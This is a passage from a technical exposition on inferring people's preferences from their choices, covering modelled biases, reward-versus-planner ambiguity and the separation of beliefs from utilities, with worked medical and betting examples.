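The patient who foresees the mistake expects only 0.41 from s2 instead of 0.63, so they take a2 to make s1 more likely. Their choices are consistent with those of a patient who never errs and has u = 0.8. The feasible set isn't empty and repeated records look the same, so the observer has no sign that the estimate is wrong. The other patient's choices might make the observer suspicious, because they imply that partial recovery is better than full recovery.

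*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) has an example with the same structure. A company's managers decide whether to advertise, and then whether to increase supply. Advertising would be best if they could count on judging sales realistically afterwards. But they suspect that advertising will make them overconfident about sales when they decide on supply, so it is better not to advertise.

#### Temptation and false beliefs

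*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) includes two kinds of systematic error in its model of the decision maker. One is a false belief, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. The other is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of discounting.

Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. Someone with a discount rate of k = 1 per day prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30th day comes, they will take the $100.

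Evans and colleagues apply this to walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Suppose a donut is worth 6 and is three steps away, and the café is worth 10 and is five steps away. With k = 1, the café's discounted value at the start is 10/6, or 1.67, and the donut's is 6/4, or 1.5, so the walker sets off for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donut is worth 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 10/3, or 3.33, so the walker goes in.

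A naive walker doesn't expect this. In the model, they predict their later choices using delays measured from the start of the walk. A sophisticated walker predicts each later choice with the delay reset to zero, as it will be when they make that choice. They may therefore take a longer route to the café to avoid passing the donuts.

Evans and colleagues work backwards from the observed path. They consider many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount strength, choice sensitivity and type of walker (non-discounting, naive or sophisticated). For each combination, they calculate how probable the path would be and multiply that by the combination's prior probability. This gives a probability for each complete explanation, including both preferences and errors.

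If a walker heads for the café but ends up in the donut store on the way, either their choices are very random or they are naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the donut, or they would not have headed for it, but not by enough to resist temptation. The long route could also mean that the walker wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The more firmly they believed it was open, the more they must have liked noodles for this to explain the path.

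##### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, 120 people saw the walker choose the café twice and knew that the walker had accurate information. They then rated explanations of the two paths. They rated giving in to temptation highest for one path and avoiding it highest for the other.

The second experiment removed this background, and people wrote their own explanations. They now mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or plain preferences, such as liking one branch of the donut store better. The model's three leading explanations of each path matched the participants'. Temptation did worse in the model because it explains these paths only for a narrow range of utilities, so most naive or sophisticated walkers would not have taken them.

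In the third experiment, the most relevant to learning utilities, a walker chose the donut store in two episodes out of three and took the long route to the café in the other. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 participants thought so too. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

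These results show that allowing for temptation can reverse the inferred preference, but they are weak evidence that the reversal is correct. The 54% had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the participants could have been evenly split. The walkers were also invented, so the experiments could test only whether the model agreed with human judges, not whether either was right about what a real person wanted. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

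#### Estimating the errors themselves

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, estimate how a decision maker departs from ideal behaviour. In their framework, a planner turns parameters, such as utilities, a discount factor and beliefs about how the world works, into behaviour. An inverse planner finds the parameters that best account for observed behaviour. The researcher fixes some parameters as a standard of ideal behaviour and estimates the rest.

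The decision maker in this framework uses one policy to turn observations into beliefs and another to turn beliefs into actions. Most earlier methods allowed only the second to be imperfect, but Jarrett and colleagues also let people misread the evidence. In their main example, the decision maker maximises expected utility minus penalties for the complexity of their decisions, their model of the world and their belief updates. The weights on these penalties are meant to capture how flexible someone's decisions are, how much surprise they tolerate and how biased their beliefs are.

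With a single decision and only the first penalty, this idea leads to a familiar formula. Suppose the patient has default probabilities for each treatment, perhaps from habit, and pays a penalty for departing from them. If the weight on the penalty is w, and the penalty is the standard measure of distance between two probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then

P(option) is proportional to default probability × exp(expected utility / w)

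With equal defaults, this is the logit rule with α = 1/w.

Habits can distort the estimate of u in a way that the observed choices don't reveal. For example, suppose a patient with u = 0.6 and w = 0.05 has a habit that gives b1 a default probability of 80%. They take b2 95% of the time after s1 but only 36% of the time after s2, although b2 is better for them in both cases. An observer who leaves habit out of the model can match both probabilities exactly with u = 0.75 and α = 12, and so wrongly conclude that the patient prefers b1 after s2.

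Adding habit to the model fixes the problem only if there is enough data to estimate the habit. The observer now has three unknowns (u, w and the default) and needs a third situation with a different comparison. Each further type of error requires still more varied situations, unless the researcher fixes its size in advance. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which parameters the researcher fixes and which they estimate. Their framework makes these assumptions explicit, but it can't show that they are true.

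### How people interpret each other's choices

People infer each other's preferences all the time, without an explicit theory of error. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked what rule would reproduce these judgements. Participants saw 47 choices between bags of sweets and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X.

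The model adds up the utilities of the sweets in each bag, applies the logit rule and then uses Bayes's rule to infer the utilities from the choice. Suppose the other sweets are each worth 1 and α is 1. If X is also worth 1, a person would choose it over a bag of four other sweets only 5% of the time. If X is worth 5, this rises to 73%, so the choice is strong evidence of liking X. Choosing a bag that contains X and three other sweets over a single different sweet is weak evidence, because a person would do so at least 95% of the time in either case.

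For an earlier paper, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, the same researchers had 43 students sort the 47 choices, and excluded two of the students as outliers. The model's ranks differed from the students' average ranks by 2.3 places on average. Two simpler rules did much worse. Ranking choices by how surprising they were was off by 7.0 places on average, and ranking them by how likely they would be if the chooser liked X best was off by 17.8. The second rule fails because it ignores other explanations for a choice. For example, someone offered only one bag will take it whether or not they like X.

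In the 2017 study's second experiment, participants compared pairs of choices, and the model again predicted their judgements, including a result that earlier theories could not explain. The third experiment found that participants did not expect others to maximise utility perfectly. People therefore seem to allow for error when they interpret someone else's choices. The choosers were hypothetical, so the experiments don't show how often these interpretations are right.

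### Can simplicity separate preferences from errors?

Each of these methods assumes something about what mistakes look like. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and has to infer the reward function and the planner from this.

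Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function fits. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward, if only one that ignores the reward altogether. Suppose a patient takes a2, then b2 after either result. At least four explanations are possible:

| What the patient wants | How the patient chooses |
|---|---|
| To recover, with u between 1/3 and 2/3 | Always takes the best option |
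| Not to recover, with all utilities reversed | Always takes the worst option |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions |
| To take a2 and b2 for their own sake | Takes whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

Watching the patient in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, although it did for the rewards of perfect choosers. However long the list of actions gets, the reversed patient still behaves exactly like the ordinary one.

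The last three explanations seem absurd, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Their argument against this solution has three steps:

1. Any correct explanation can generate the behaviour, just by applying the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
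2. The fixed list and the momentary reward can be built from a description of the behaviour with a few extra lines of code. They are therefore among the shortest explanations available.
3. Any explanation can be reversed by putting two minus signs in the program, one in the planner and one in the reward. The reversed version is almost exactly as short.

The length of an explanation depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The proof therefore assumes a language in which operations like reversing a sign or finding a maximum are short to write.

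These steps show that simplicity can't single out the true explanation, but they don't show that it favours a false one by much. The ordinary patient in the table, who maximises expected utility with a simple u, may also have a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for real people the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify the size of every bias in every situation. They point out that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational. They present the claim about length as a conjecture, and the argument about reversed preferences doesn't depend on it.

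Getting the split wrong can lead to very bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and others. It implies that if every reward function remains possible, any policy for helping the person could have at least half of the largest possible regret.

#### How much do we need to assume?

People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient to learn preferences.

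The logit version of the two-decision example shows that a small problem may need only a few assumptions. Assuming α is positive rules out the reversed patient, since a negative α with reversed utilities gives the same choice probabilities. Assuming the patient has no default treatment rules out the fixed list. Because utility depends only on the outcome, the patient can't want a2 or b2 for its own sake. With these assumptions and a single α, two choice probabilities determine u exactly.

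This reply is strong for laboratory gambles, where the experimenter controls the outcomes and can add situations to test whether one α fits them all. It is weaker outside the laboratory, where α may vary and habits are common. A wrong model can fit two situations perfectly, as it did for the patient with a habit.

A weaker assumption is that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. It works with any pattern of random error, but it gives only a range for u. It fails when a bias makes people choose the worse option most of the time, as with the patient who loses their nerve.

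The list of biases that Evans and colleagues use can handle this kind of case if it includes the right bias. Here, it would have to include losing one's nerve for their model to recover u = 0.3. Even then, the record would fit both a frightened patient with u = 0.3 and a calm one with u = 0.8, so the inference would depend on the prior. Known classes of simplified rules, like those of the doctor who ignores the ECG, also work only if the observer has described the right shortcut.

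Evidence other than the choices themselves can help identify mistakes. If a patient says afterwards that they wish they had taken b2, or asks a friend to hold them to it, the observer has a reason to treat b1 as a mistake. But this assumes that what people say on reflection is closer to what they want than what they do under pressure. That assumption is reasonable for someone frightened by a test result, but the observer can't confirm it from choices alone.

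### Predicting the choice or knowing what someone wants

A model can predict choices perfectly even if it misidentifies which ones reflect preferences and which are errors. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that assumes this person wants to smoke may predict whether they will smoke tomorrow as well as one that treats smoking as a failure of will.

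An accurate utility function can even produce worse predictions than an inaccurate one. For the patient who loses their nerve and foresees it, an observer who knows that u is exactly 0.3 but assumes perfect choices will wrongly predict a1, and b2 after s2. An observer who makes the same assumption but believes that u is 0.8 will predict every choice correctly. The tolerances calculated earlier for a perfect chooser therefore don't apply to this patient. Whether predictions are correct depends on the combination of the utilities and the error model.

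An assistant that acts for the patient needs to know the patient's true utilities. If it believes that u is 0.8, it will choose a2, then b2 after s1 and b1 after s2, repeating the mistake the patient would have made. By the patient's true utilities, this strategy is worth 0.568, while a1 followed by b2 would be worth 0.627.

An observer who has a patient's preferences backwards can predict every choice correctly and still give the worst possible help. Suppose the patient has u = 0.6 and never errs, but the observer thinks that the patient hates recovering and always picks the option they like least. The observer's predictions will all be right. But an assistant acting on this belief would choose a2 and then b1 after either result. That strategy is worth 0.545, the lowest value any strategy can have, instead of 0.72.

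## Can preferences be told apart from beliefs?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the observer knows what probabilities the decision maker believes. If a patient takes b1 after s2, the observer can conclude that u is above 2/3 only if the patient believes the probabilities in the diagram. Suppose the patient thinks that b2 brings full recovery 50% of the time instead of 60%, and no recovery 40% instead of 30%. To them, b2 is worth 0.5 + 0.1u, while b1 is still worth 0.2 + 0.7u, so they prefer b1 when u is above 0.5. A patient with u = 0.6 would then take b1, and an observer using the diagram's probabilities would overestimate u.

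A much smaller difference in belief can also change the choice. Each percentage point of probability that the patient moves from full recovery to no recovery lowers the threshold for u by about 0.017. At four points, the threshold falls to 0.6 and this patient is indifferent.

### One bet, two explanations

Suppose someone will pay up to $6 for a ticket that wins a bottle of wine if it rains tomorrow. For small sums, we can treat the value of the ticket as the probability of winning times the value of the wine. We can't tell from the price alone whether the person thinks rain has a 20% chance and values the wine at $30, or thinks it has a 60% chance and values the wine at $10, because both products are $6.

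A second ticket, which wins the same wine if it stays dry, separates the two explanations. The person who values the wine at $30 would pay $24 for this ticket, and the other would pay $4. One of the two tickets always wins, so the amounts each person would pay for them add up to the value that person places on the wine.

The observer could also use an event with an agreed probability. A ticket that wins the wine on a coin toss is worth $15 to one person and $5 to the other. Even a choice between the rain ticket and the coin ticket shows whether the person thinks rain is more likely than not, however much they like wine. These methods all assume that the wine is worth the same whether or not it rains.

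### When the value depends on the event

Now suppose the prize is an umbrella, and the person would pay $6 for the ticket that wins if it rains and $2 for the ticket that wins if it stays dry. Many combinations of belief and value fit both prices:

| Believed chance of rain | Value of the umbrella if it rains | Value if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $8 | $8 |
| 50% | $12 | $4 |
| 25% | $24 | $2.67 |

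Economists call utility that varies in this way state-dependent. Offering cash instead of an umbrella might solve the problem here, but the value of cash can also depend on events. A farmer who would rather receive $1,000 in a drought than in a rainy year may expect a drought, or may need the money more if the crops fail.

If utility can depend on the event in any way at all, no series of bets can separate it from belief. Let p(s) be the probability of state s and U(x, s) the utility of getting x in that state. The expected utility of an option is

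Σ p(s) × U(x, s)

If we replace the probabilities p(s) with any others, q(s), that are positive in the same states, and replace the utility U(x, s) with U(x, s) × p(s)/q(s), each term in the sum stays the same. Every option therefore has the same expected utility, and the choices don't change. The choice probabilities under the logit rule also stay the same, so mistakes don't help the observer either.

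Seeing how the farmer's choices change with new evidence may not separate beliefs from preferences. Suppose the farmer values $1 in a drought as much as $3 in a rainy year. One explanation is that he thinks the chance of drought is 75% and needs money equally in both. Another is that he thinks the chance is 50% and needs money three times as much in a drought. If a forecast doubles the odds of a drought, he will value $1 in a drought as much as $6 in a rainy year under either explanation.

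A forecast that gives a specific probability does help tell the two explanations apart, if the farmer believes it. Once the farmer accepts that the chance of drought is 50%, $1 in a drought is worth as much to them as $1 in a rainy year under the first explanation, and as much as $3 under the second. The difference matters to an adviser who knows the chance really is 50%. Under the first explanation, a false belief is about to lead the farmer to buy too much drought insurance, while under the second, the farmer has a good reason to buy it.

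An influence diagram shows state-dependent utility as an arrow from the uncertain event to the utility node. The wine tickets reveal beliefs only if there is no such arrow.

### Revising a model after a wrong prediction

In 1999, Suryadi and Gmytrasiewicz proposed a way to learn about another agent, human or software, without assuming that its beliefs are known. The observer keeps several influence diagrams of the agent and gives each a probability of being correct, based on how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. If none is likely to be correct, the observer changes the abilities, preferences or beliefs in one of them and evaluates the new version alongside the others.

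Shahine and Banerjee, in *Player Modeling using Knowledge Transfer*, describe how the revisions work. If the agent does something that the diagram doesn't include, the observer adds it as an option. If the agent never takes an option and consistently picks the next most likely one instead, the observer can delete it. Preferences are a weighted sum of features, such as a hunter's distance from its prey. After a wrong prediction, the observer changes each weight by

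learning rate × (feature's expected value under the action taken − its expected value under the action predicted)

For the patient, we can treat the three outcomes as features, so each feature's expected value is the probability of that outcome. Suppose the observer starts with utilities of (0, 0.7, 1) and wrongly predicts b1 after s2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the patient's choice of b2 changes the utilities to (0.02, 0.64, 1.04), or u = 0.61 on the normalised scale, so the observer now predicts b2.

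This correction takes the beliefs as given, but a wrong prediction doesn't show which part of the diagram is wrong. Suppose the observer thinks u is 0.6, but the patient takes b1 after s2. The observer could raise u to 0.7, or keep u at 0.6 and lower the believed chance of full recovery under b2 from 60% to 50%. Both revised diagrams predict a2, then b2 after s1 and b1 after s2. They will always predict equally well, so whichever the observer considered more probable at the start will remain more probable.

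The two revisions predict different choices only if the patient's beliefs change. If a doctor convinces the patient that b2 brings full recovery 60% of the time, the patient with u = 0.6 will switch to b2, while the patient with u = 0.7 will still take b1.

*Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, by Han and Gmytrasiewicz, presents a later method that estimates another agent's beliefs, preferences and rationality together. In experiments, it learned accurate models and outperformed methods that don't attribute beliefs or preferences to the agent. But when two explanations predict the same behaviour, no method can tell from behaviour alone which is correct.

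### Beliefs about someone else's preferences

A negotiator who makes a generous offer may want to be generous, or may think the other side would reject anything less. *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) tried to separate these explanations using a board game.

Each player tries to move a piece to a goal square, and needs a chip of the right colour to enter each square. A player earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 25 for each square they fall short, and earns 10 for each unused chip. One player, the proposer, offers to exchange chips with another, the responder, who can accept, refuse or take an outside offer that the proposer can't see. In one example, an exchange would bring the proposer to the goal and raise their score by 115 points, while the responder would gain only 15.

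In the model, a proposer's utility is a weighted sum of their own gain and the responder's gain. The proposer believes that the responder also weighs both gains, perhaps differently, and uses a logit rule to choose between the offer, the outside offer and no deal. The proposer's expected utility from making an offer is their utility if the responder accepts it, multiplied by the probability they assign to acceptance. The proposer also uses a logit rule, based on these expected utilities, to choose an offer.

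#### Checking the proof

Ficici and Pfeffer prove that choices can identify both preferences and beliefs. They start with offers that differ in a single number, x. The proposer's utility is wx, the proposer thinks that the responder's utility is vx, and z is the believed utility of the outside offer. The expected utility of making the offer is then

wx / (1 + (1 + e^z) × e^(−vx))

The observer can measure this number because the proposer can always offer to exchange nothing, which has an expected utility of 0. The log-odds of making another offer instead of this one equal the other offer's expected utility, with the choice sensitivity absorbed into w.

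The proof then has two steps:

1. If v is positive, the proposer expects the responder to accept any very large offer. Expected utility approaches wx, so its slope reveals w.
2. Dividing expected utility by wx gives the believed probability of acceptance. Its log-odds are vx − log(1 + e^z), a straight line whose slope reveals v and whose height reveals z.

For the second step, Ficici and Pfeffer look only at the term z − vx, leaving out part of the formula, but the log-odds lead to the same conclusion. The proof also holds if v or w is negative.

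It fails if w or v is 0, a case Ficici and Pfeffer skip. If w is 0, every offer has an expected utility of 0 and the choices contain no information about beliefs. If v is 0, the proposer thinks the size of the offer doesn't affect acceptance, and expected utility is wx / (2 + e^z). Doubling both w and 2 + e^z then leaves every choice probability the same.

The first step also relies on very large offers. Compare a proposer who has w = 1, v = 1 and z = 0 with one who cares twice as much but is more pessimistic about acceptance, with w = 2, v = 0.8 and z = 1.39:

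| Size of the offer (x) | Expected utility for the first proposer | Expected utility for the second proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 4.93 | 9.16 |

With small offers, it would take an enormous number of choices to tell these proposers apart. With large ones, it is easy.

Another gap appears if the proposer thinks that there are several types of responder. Ficici and Pfeffer argue that expected utility still becomes a straight line for extreme offers, so the first step still works. But if 60% of responders would accept a very large x and 40% would refuse it, the slope is 0.6w, not w. The other 40% would accept a very negative x, where the slope is 0.4w, so adding the two slopes recovers w. Their sum doesn't identify the believed preferences of each type or their shares of the population.

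The proof covers one type of proposer. Ficici and Pfeffer acknowledge that different mixtures of proposers might produce the same behaviour. The model they fitted to human players has two types of proposer, each of which believes there are two types of responder, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the model's estimates are unique.

#### What the players believed

The experiment had 69 players and produced 536 offers. Ficici and Pfeffer tested four hypotheses about the proposers' beliefs, along with a model in which proposers ignore the responder and another in which they choose at random. For each, we can convert the published fit on new data into an average probability that the model gave to the offer a player actually made:

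| Assumption about proposers | Average probability of the actual offer |
|---|---|
| Each type has its own beliefs, which may be wrong | 1.71% |
| All types share the same beliefs, which may be wrong | 1.69% |
| Beliefs are correct | 1.68% |
| Proposers ignore the responder | 1.20% |
| Proposers think responders have the same preferences as themselves | 1.11% |
| Proposers choose at random | 0.67% |

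The percentages are low because a proposer had roughly 40 to 400 possible offers. The clearest result is that proposers did not assume that responders were like themselves. A model with that assumption predicted worse than one that left out beliefs.

The evidence that their beliefs were wrong is much weaker. The model with separate, possibly false beliefs fitted only slightly better than the one with correct beliefs (p = 0.07), and the difference between separate and shared beliefs was even less certain (p = 0.14).

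The proposers' estimated beliefs look quite wrong. Judging by the responders' own decisions, about 67% of them cared strongly about their own gain, while the rest cared less about it and more about keeping points from the proposer. In a representative run, one type of proposer, about 74% of the total, thought the two kinds of responder were almost equally common, while the other type thought 97% of responders were of the first kind. These numbers depend on the mixture of types, the part of the model that the proof doesn't cover.

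Assuming correct beliefs made predictions of offers in this game only slightly less accurate on average, although the two models ranked some offers differently in particular games. Proposers may also make generous offers because they dislike the risk of a refusal, a third explanation that Ficici and Pfeffer mention but leave out of their model.

### Identified but imprecise

Even when choices identify beliefs and utilities in principle, an observer may learn little about either from a realistic number of choices. Helzner simulated people who choose between options without being told the probabilities. Each person uses five features of each option to form probabilities for three outcomes. The observer has to estimate how the person forms these probabilities, as well as their utilities and their choice sensitivity, α.

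The estimates of α were good. In 50 simulations, the 90% interval contained the true value 45 times, as expected. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were much wider because a change in one can largely offset a change in the other, as with the wine ticket. Helzner points out that changes in α could in principle be offset too, so the good estimates of α depend on the simulated options and the observer's prior.

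In 100 simulations, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with choices that had stated probabilities narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8% and didn't measurably change the average error of the utility estimates. The replacements should have helped more, because beliefs play no part in choices with stated probabilities. As we saw earlier, the log-odds of such choices identify the utilities if the lotteries are varied enough, and Helzner checked that these were.

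The swap didn't measurably improve the estimates of α either. Doubling the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27%, so the amount of data mattered more for estimating α than the kind of data.

#### Why the gain was so small

Identification assumes that the observer knows the exact choice probabilities, but 25 choices give only a rough estimate of them. Take the standard gamble, with a stated chance p of full recovery. Under the logit rule, the log-odds of taking it are α(p − u). Even if the observer knows α and sets p close to u, where choices are most informative, the standard error of u after n choices is about

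2 / (α√n)

| Choice sensitivity (α) | Standard error of u after 25 choices | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 400 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 25 |

Half of Helzner's simulated people had an α below 1, and only about 5% had one above 5. The observer's prior treated all values of u between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 0.29, so a measurement with a standard error of 0.4 adds little information. Helzner also didn't choose the lotteries to be informative about utilities, and suggests that more informative ones would help, though less so when α is small.

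When people's utilities are hard to learn from their choices, those choices also depend little on the utilities. With α = 1, a patient with u = 0.6 has a 51% chance of taking b2 after s2. An observer who thinks that u is 0.2 predicts 57%, so an error of 0.4 in u shifts the prediction by only six percentage points. The same error could make an assistant choose the wrong option on the patient's behalf, because the assistant would always pick the option that is best under its estimate of u.

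#### A test on two language models

Helzner also applied the method to two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose between insurance claims that might need investigating, and between bets on urns, some with partly unknown contents. Helzner collected about 300 choices at each of five settings of the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

GPT-4o's estimated α fell as the temperature rose in both tasks. In the urn task, it fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. Claude showed no clear trend in either task, but temperature may still have had an effect. In the insurance task, the test could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's fall was about 25.

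The test couldn't recover the models' beliefs, however many choices Helzner collected. Each task had 30 options described by 32 features, so the beliefs depended on 64 unknown numbers in the insurance task and 96 in the urn task, but 30 options allow at most 29 independent comparisons of expected utility.

This also limits what the urn task can show about ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown probabilities. A model that avoids such bets may be ambiguity-averse, or it may have pessimistic beliefs about them. The method could attribute the avoidance to pessimism or, if no beliefs fit it well, to a lower α.

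### People who pay for information

Beliefs are easier to separate from preferences when people can investigate their options before choosing. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study people who have a prior belief about what each option is worth and can learn more. Each unit of information, measured as the average reduction in their uncertainty, lowers their utility by λ. They keep learning only while the expected benefit outweighs this loss, so they still make some mistakes.

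The resulting choice rule is

P(option) is proportional to average choice probability × exp(actual payoff / λ)

This rule looks like the one for a patient with a habit, except that the average choice probability replaces the habit. That average is how often the person expects to choose the option before learning anything, so it depends on their prior beliefs.

Suppose a shopper is choosing between a familiar phone and a new one, which is either better by 1 or worse by 1. With λ = 0.5, two shoppers with different priors behave like this:

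| Believed chance that the new phone is better | Buys it when it is worse | Buys it when it is better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 88% |
| 60% | 19% | 93% |

For both shoppers, the log-odds of buying the new phone are 4 higher when it is better than when it isn't. The payoff differs by 2 between the two cases, so λ must be 2/4 = 0.5. The shopper's prior doesn't change this result, because it affects the log-odds by the same amount in both cases and cancels. An ordinary bet doesn't allow this comparison, because the person can't find out the answer, so their choice doesn't depend on it.

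Kristensen and Zhu prove a general version for problems with at least three options. If the researcher can observe all the ways in which people differ, people's choices identify the uncertain payoffs and the cost of information, up to the usual normalisation. The researcher doesn't need to know people's prior beliefs, and those beliefs can be wrong.

The payoffs that people know from the start, such as how much they mind the price, are harder to identify. A shopper may buy the new phone more often either because they expect it to be better or because they like its colour. If the researcher knows the prior, choices identify these payoffs too. Otherwise, the researcher must assume much more about these payoffs, for example that part of their effect is already known. Once all the payoffs and the cost are identified, the choices also reveal the prior.

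This last result does not hold when people differ in ways the researcher can't observe, unless the researcher assumes that the prior is not too far from the true probabilities. The researcher must also know which features people see without investigating.

Finally, preferences can be told apart from beliefs only if people do some investigating. The shopper who gives the new phone a 60% chance of being better stops checking and buys it every time once λ passes about 2.5. Beyond that point, a higher λ, a more optimistic belief or a fondness for the colour would all explain the same purchases.

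## Do utilities that fit past choices predict choices in new situations?

Any u between 1/3 and 2/3 reproduces the whole strategy of the patient with u = 0.6. In the standard gamble, this patient chooses between a guaranteed partial recovery and a chance p of full recovery, and takes the guaranteed recovery whenever u is greater than p. At p = 0.5, they take the guaranteed recovery, but an observer who estimates u at 0.4 expects them to gamble, despite having predicted every earlier choice correctly.

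The observer can see this danger in advance by checking whether every utility function u that fits the past choices gives the same prediction. If so, the prediction is secure. If p is below 1/3, every such u predicts the guaranteed recovery, and if p is above 2/3, every one predicts the gamble. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the prediction depends on which u the observer picked.

To check a predicted choice between two options, the observer can use linear programming to find the smallest and largest difference in expected utility that the feasible set allows. If both have the same sign, every utility function in the set gives the same prediction. For the patient, it is enough to check u = 1/3 and u = 2/3. For an early decision, checking the ends of a range is not enough, because the same first choice can be best at both ends but not in the middle, as a1 is for u = 0.2 and u = 1.2.

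### Enough for what purpose?

This is the test from Skalse and colleagues that we met earlier. Applied to the patient, it gives these results for different types of data:

| What the observer knows | Best strategy in the two-decision example | Logit choice probabilities there | Preference between a guaranteed partial recovery and the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking of the three outcomes | Only b2 after s1 | No | No |
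| All the choices of a patient who never errs | Yes | No | Only if p is below 1/3 or above 2/3 |
| Exact logit probabilities after s1 and s2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern in repeated decision problems. Most of the data sources they study are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, because the remaining ambiguity, such as potential shaping, doesn't change which policy is best. An exception is a perfectly reliable ranking of possible courses of events, which doesn't show how much better one is than another. This matters when outcomes depend on chance. Rankings with logit errors do contain this information.

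Combining two sources of data provably reduces the ambiguity about the utility function whenever each rules out something the other leaves open. But in a single environment, most sources leave similar possibilities open, so data from a second environment may help more than a second type of data from the first.

### New probabilities

After some changes in probability, every fitted u still makes the same prediction. Suppose another clinic's treatments lead to s1 with probabilities different from the original 0.3 and 0.75. Every u between 1/3 and 1 makes s1 better than s2, so every fitted u predicts that the patient will take whichever treatment makes s1 more likely.

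Changes to the second treatment are riskier. Suppose the chance of full recovery under b2 after s2 changes, with the chance of no recovery making up the difference:

| Chance of full recovery under b2 | The patient takes b2 if u is below | Prediction from the fitted range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.83 | b2 |
| 0.6 (original) | 0.67 | b2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Depends on u |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | b1 |

If b2 improves, the prediction still holds, because patients who already preferred b2 have one more reason to do so. If b2 gets slightly worse, the prediction becomes uncertain, but if it gets much worse, we can confidently predict that patients will no longer prefer it.

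In repeated problems, even a tiny change in probability can leave an observer unable to make any prediction. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the observer infers from the choices that its average reward is 0.5. The rewards for reaching the two states could be 1 and 0, or 10 and −9. If the first state becomes 51% likely, the average is 0.51 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, and more extreme rewards could make it any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the data leave the rewards for individual states ambiguous in this way, the average rewards that fit the data are unconstrained wherever the new probabilities differ from the old ones.

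The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it allows rewards of any size. If both rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the new average can only be between 0.49 and 0.51. The theorem also requires a reward that depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this ambiguity disappears, though others remain.

### New options

A perfect chooser makes the same choice after losing an option they had rejected. But if they lose the option they had chosen, an observer needs to know how they rank the remaining options to predict their new choice, and their past choices may not show this.

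Choice probabilities make it easier to predict what someone will choose after an option is removed. In the earlier example, the third treatment, b3, is available after s2 and is slightly better than b2. A logit patient with u = 0.6 and α = 20 takes b1 17% of the time, b2 37% and b3 46%. If b3 is withdrawn, the odds between b1 and b2 stay the same, so the patient takes b2 37/(37 + 17), or 69%, of the time. The observer can calculate this without knowing u or α.

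The same is true when people plan ahead. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, prove this for economists' models of repeated choices. Choices in these models never identify the utilities without further assumptions, but they do identify what people would do if an option disappeared, as long as the remaining options still lead to the same situations with the same probabilities.

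Choices are harder to predict when an option is added. Suppose the observer knows only how often the patient takes b1 and b2 after s2, which gives log-odds of 0.8 for b2 against b1. If a new treatment's outcome probabilities are exactly halfway between those of b1 and b2, its log-odds against b1 must be 0.4, whatever u is. But if the new treatment is b3, its log-odds against b1 are 1.0 for a patient with u = 0.6 and α = 20, and 0.4 for one with u = 0 and α = 2, even though both patients fit the old data.

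Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove a corresponding condition for repeated choices. Past choices determine behaviour with the new option only if its payoffs and its effects on future situations are suitable combinations of those of existing options. The researcher must also specify how the random influences on the new option relate to those on the old ones. The logit rule treats them as independent, which is wrong if the new treatment is b2 in a different box. The rule would then predict that more patients choose b2 when it comes in two boxes than when it came in one.

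### New payoffs

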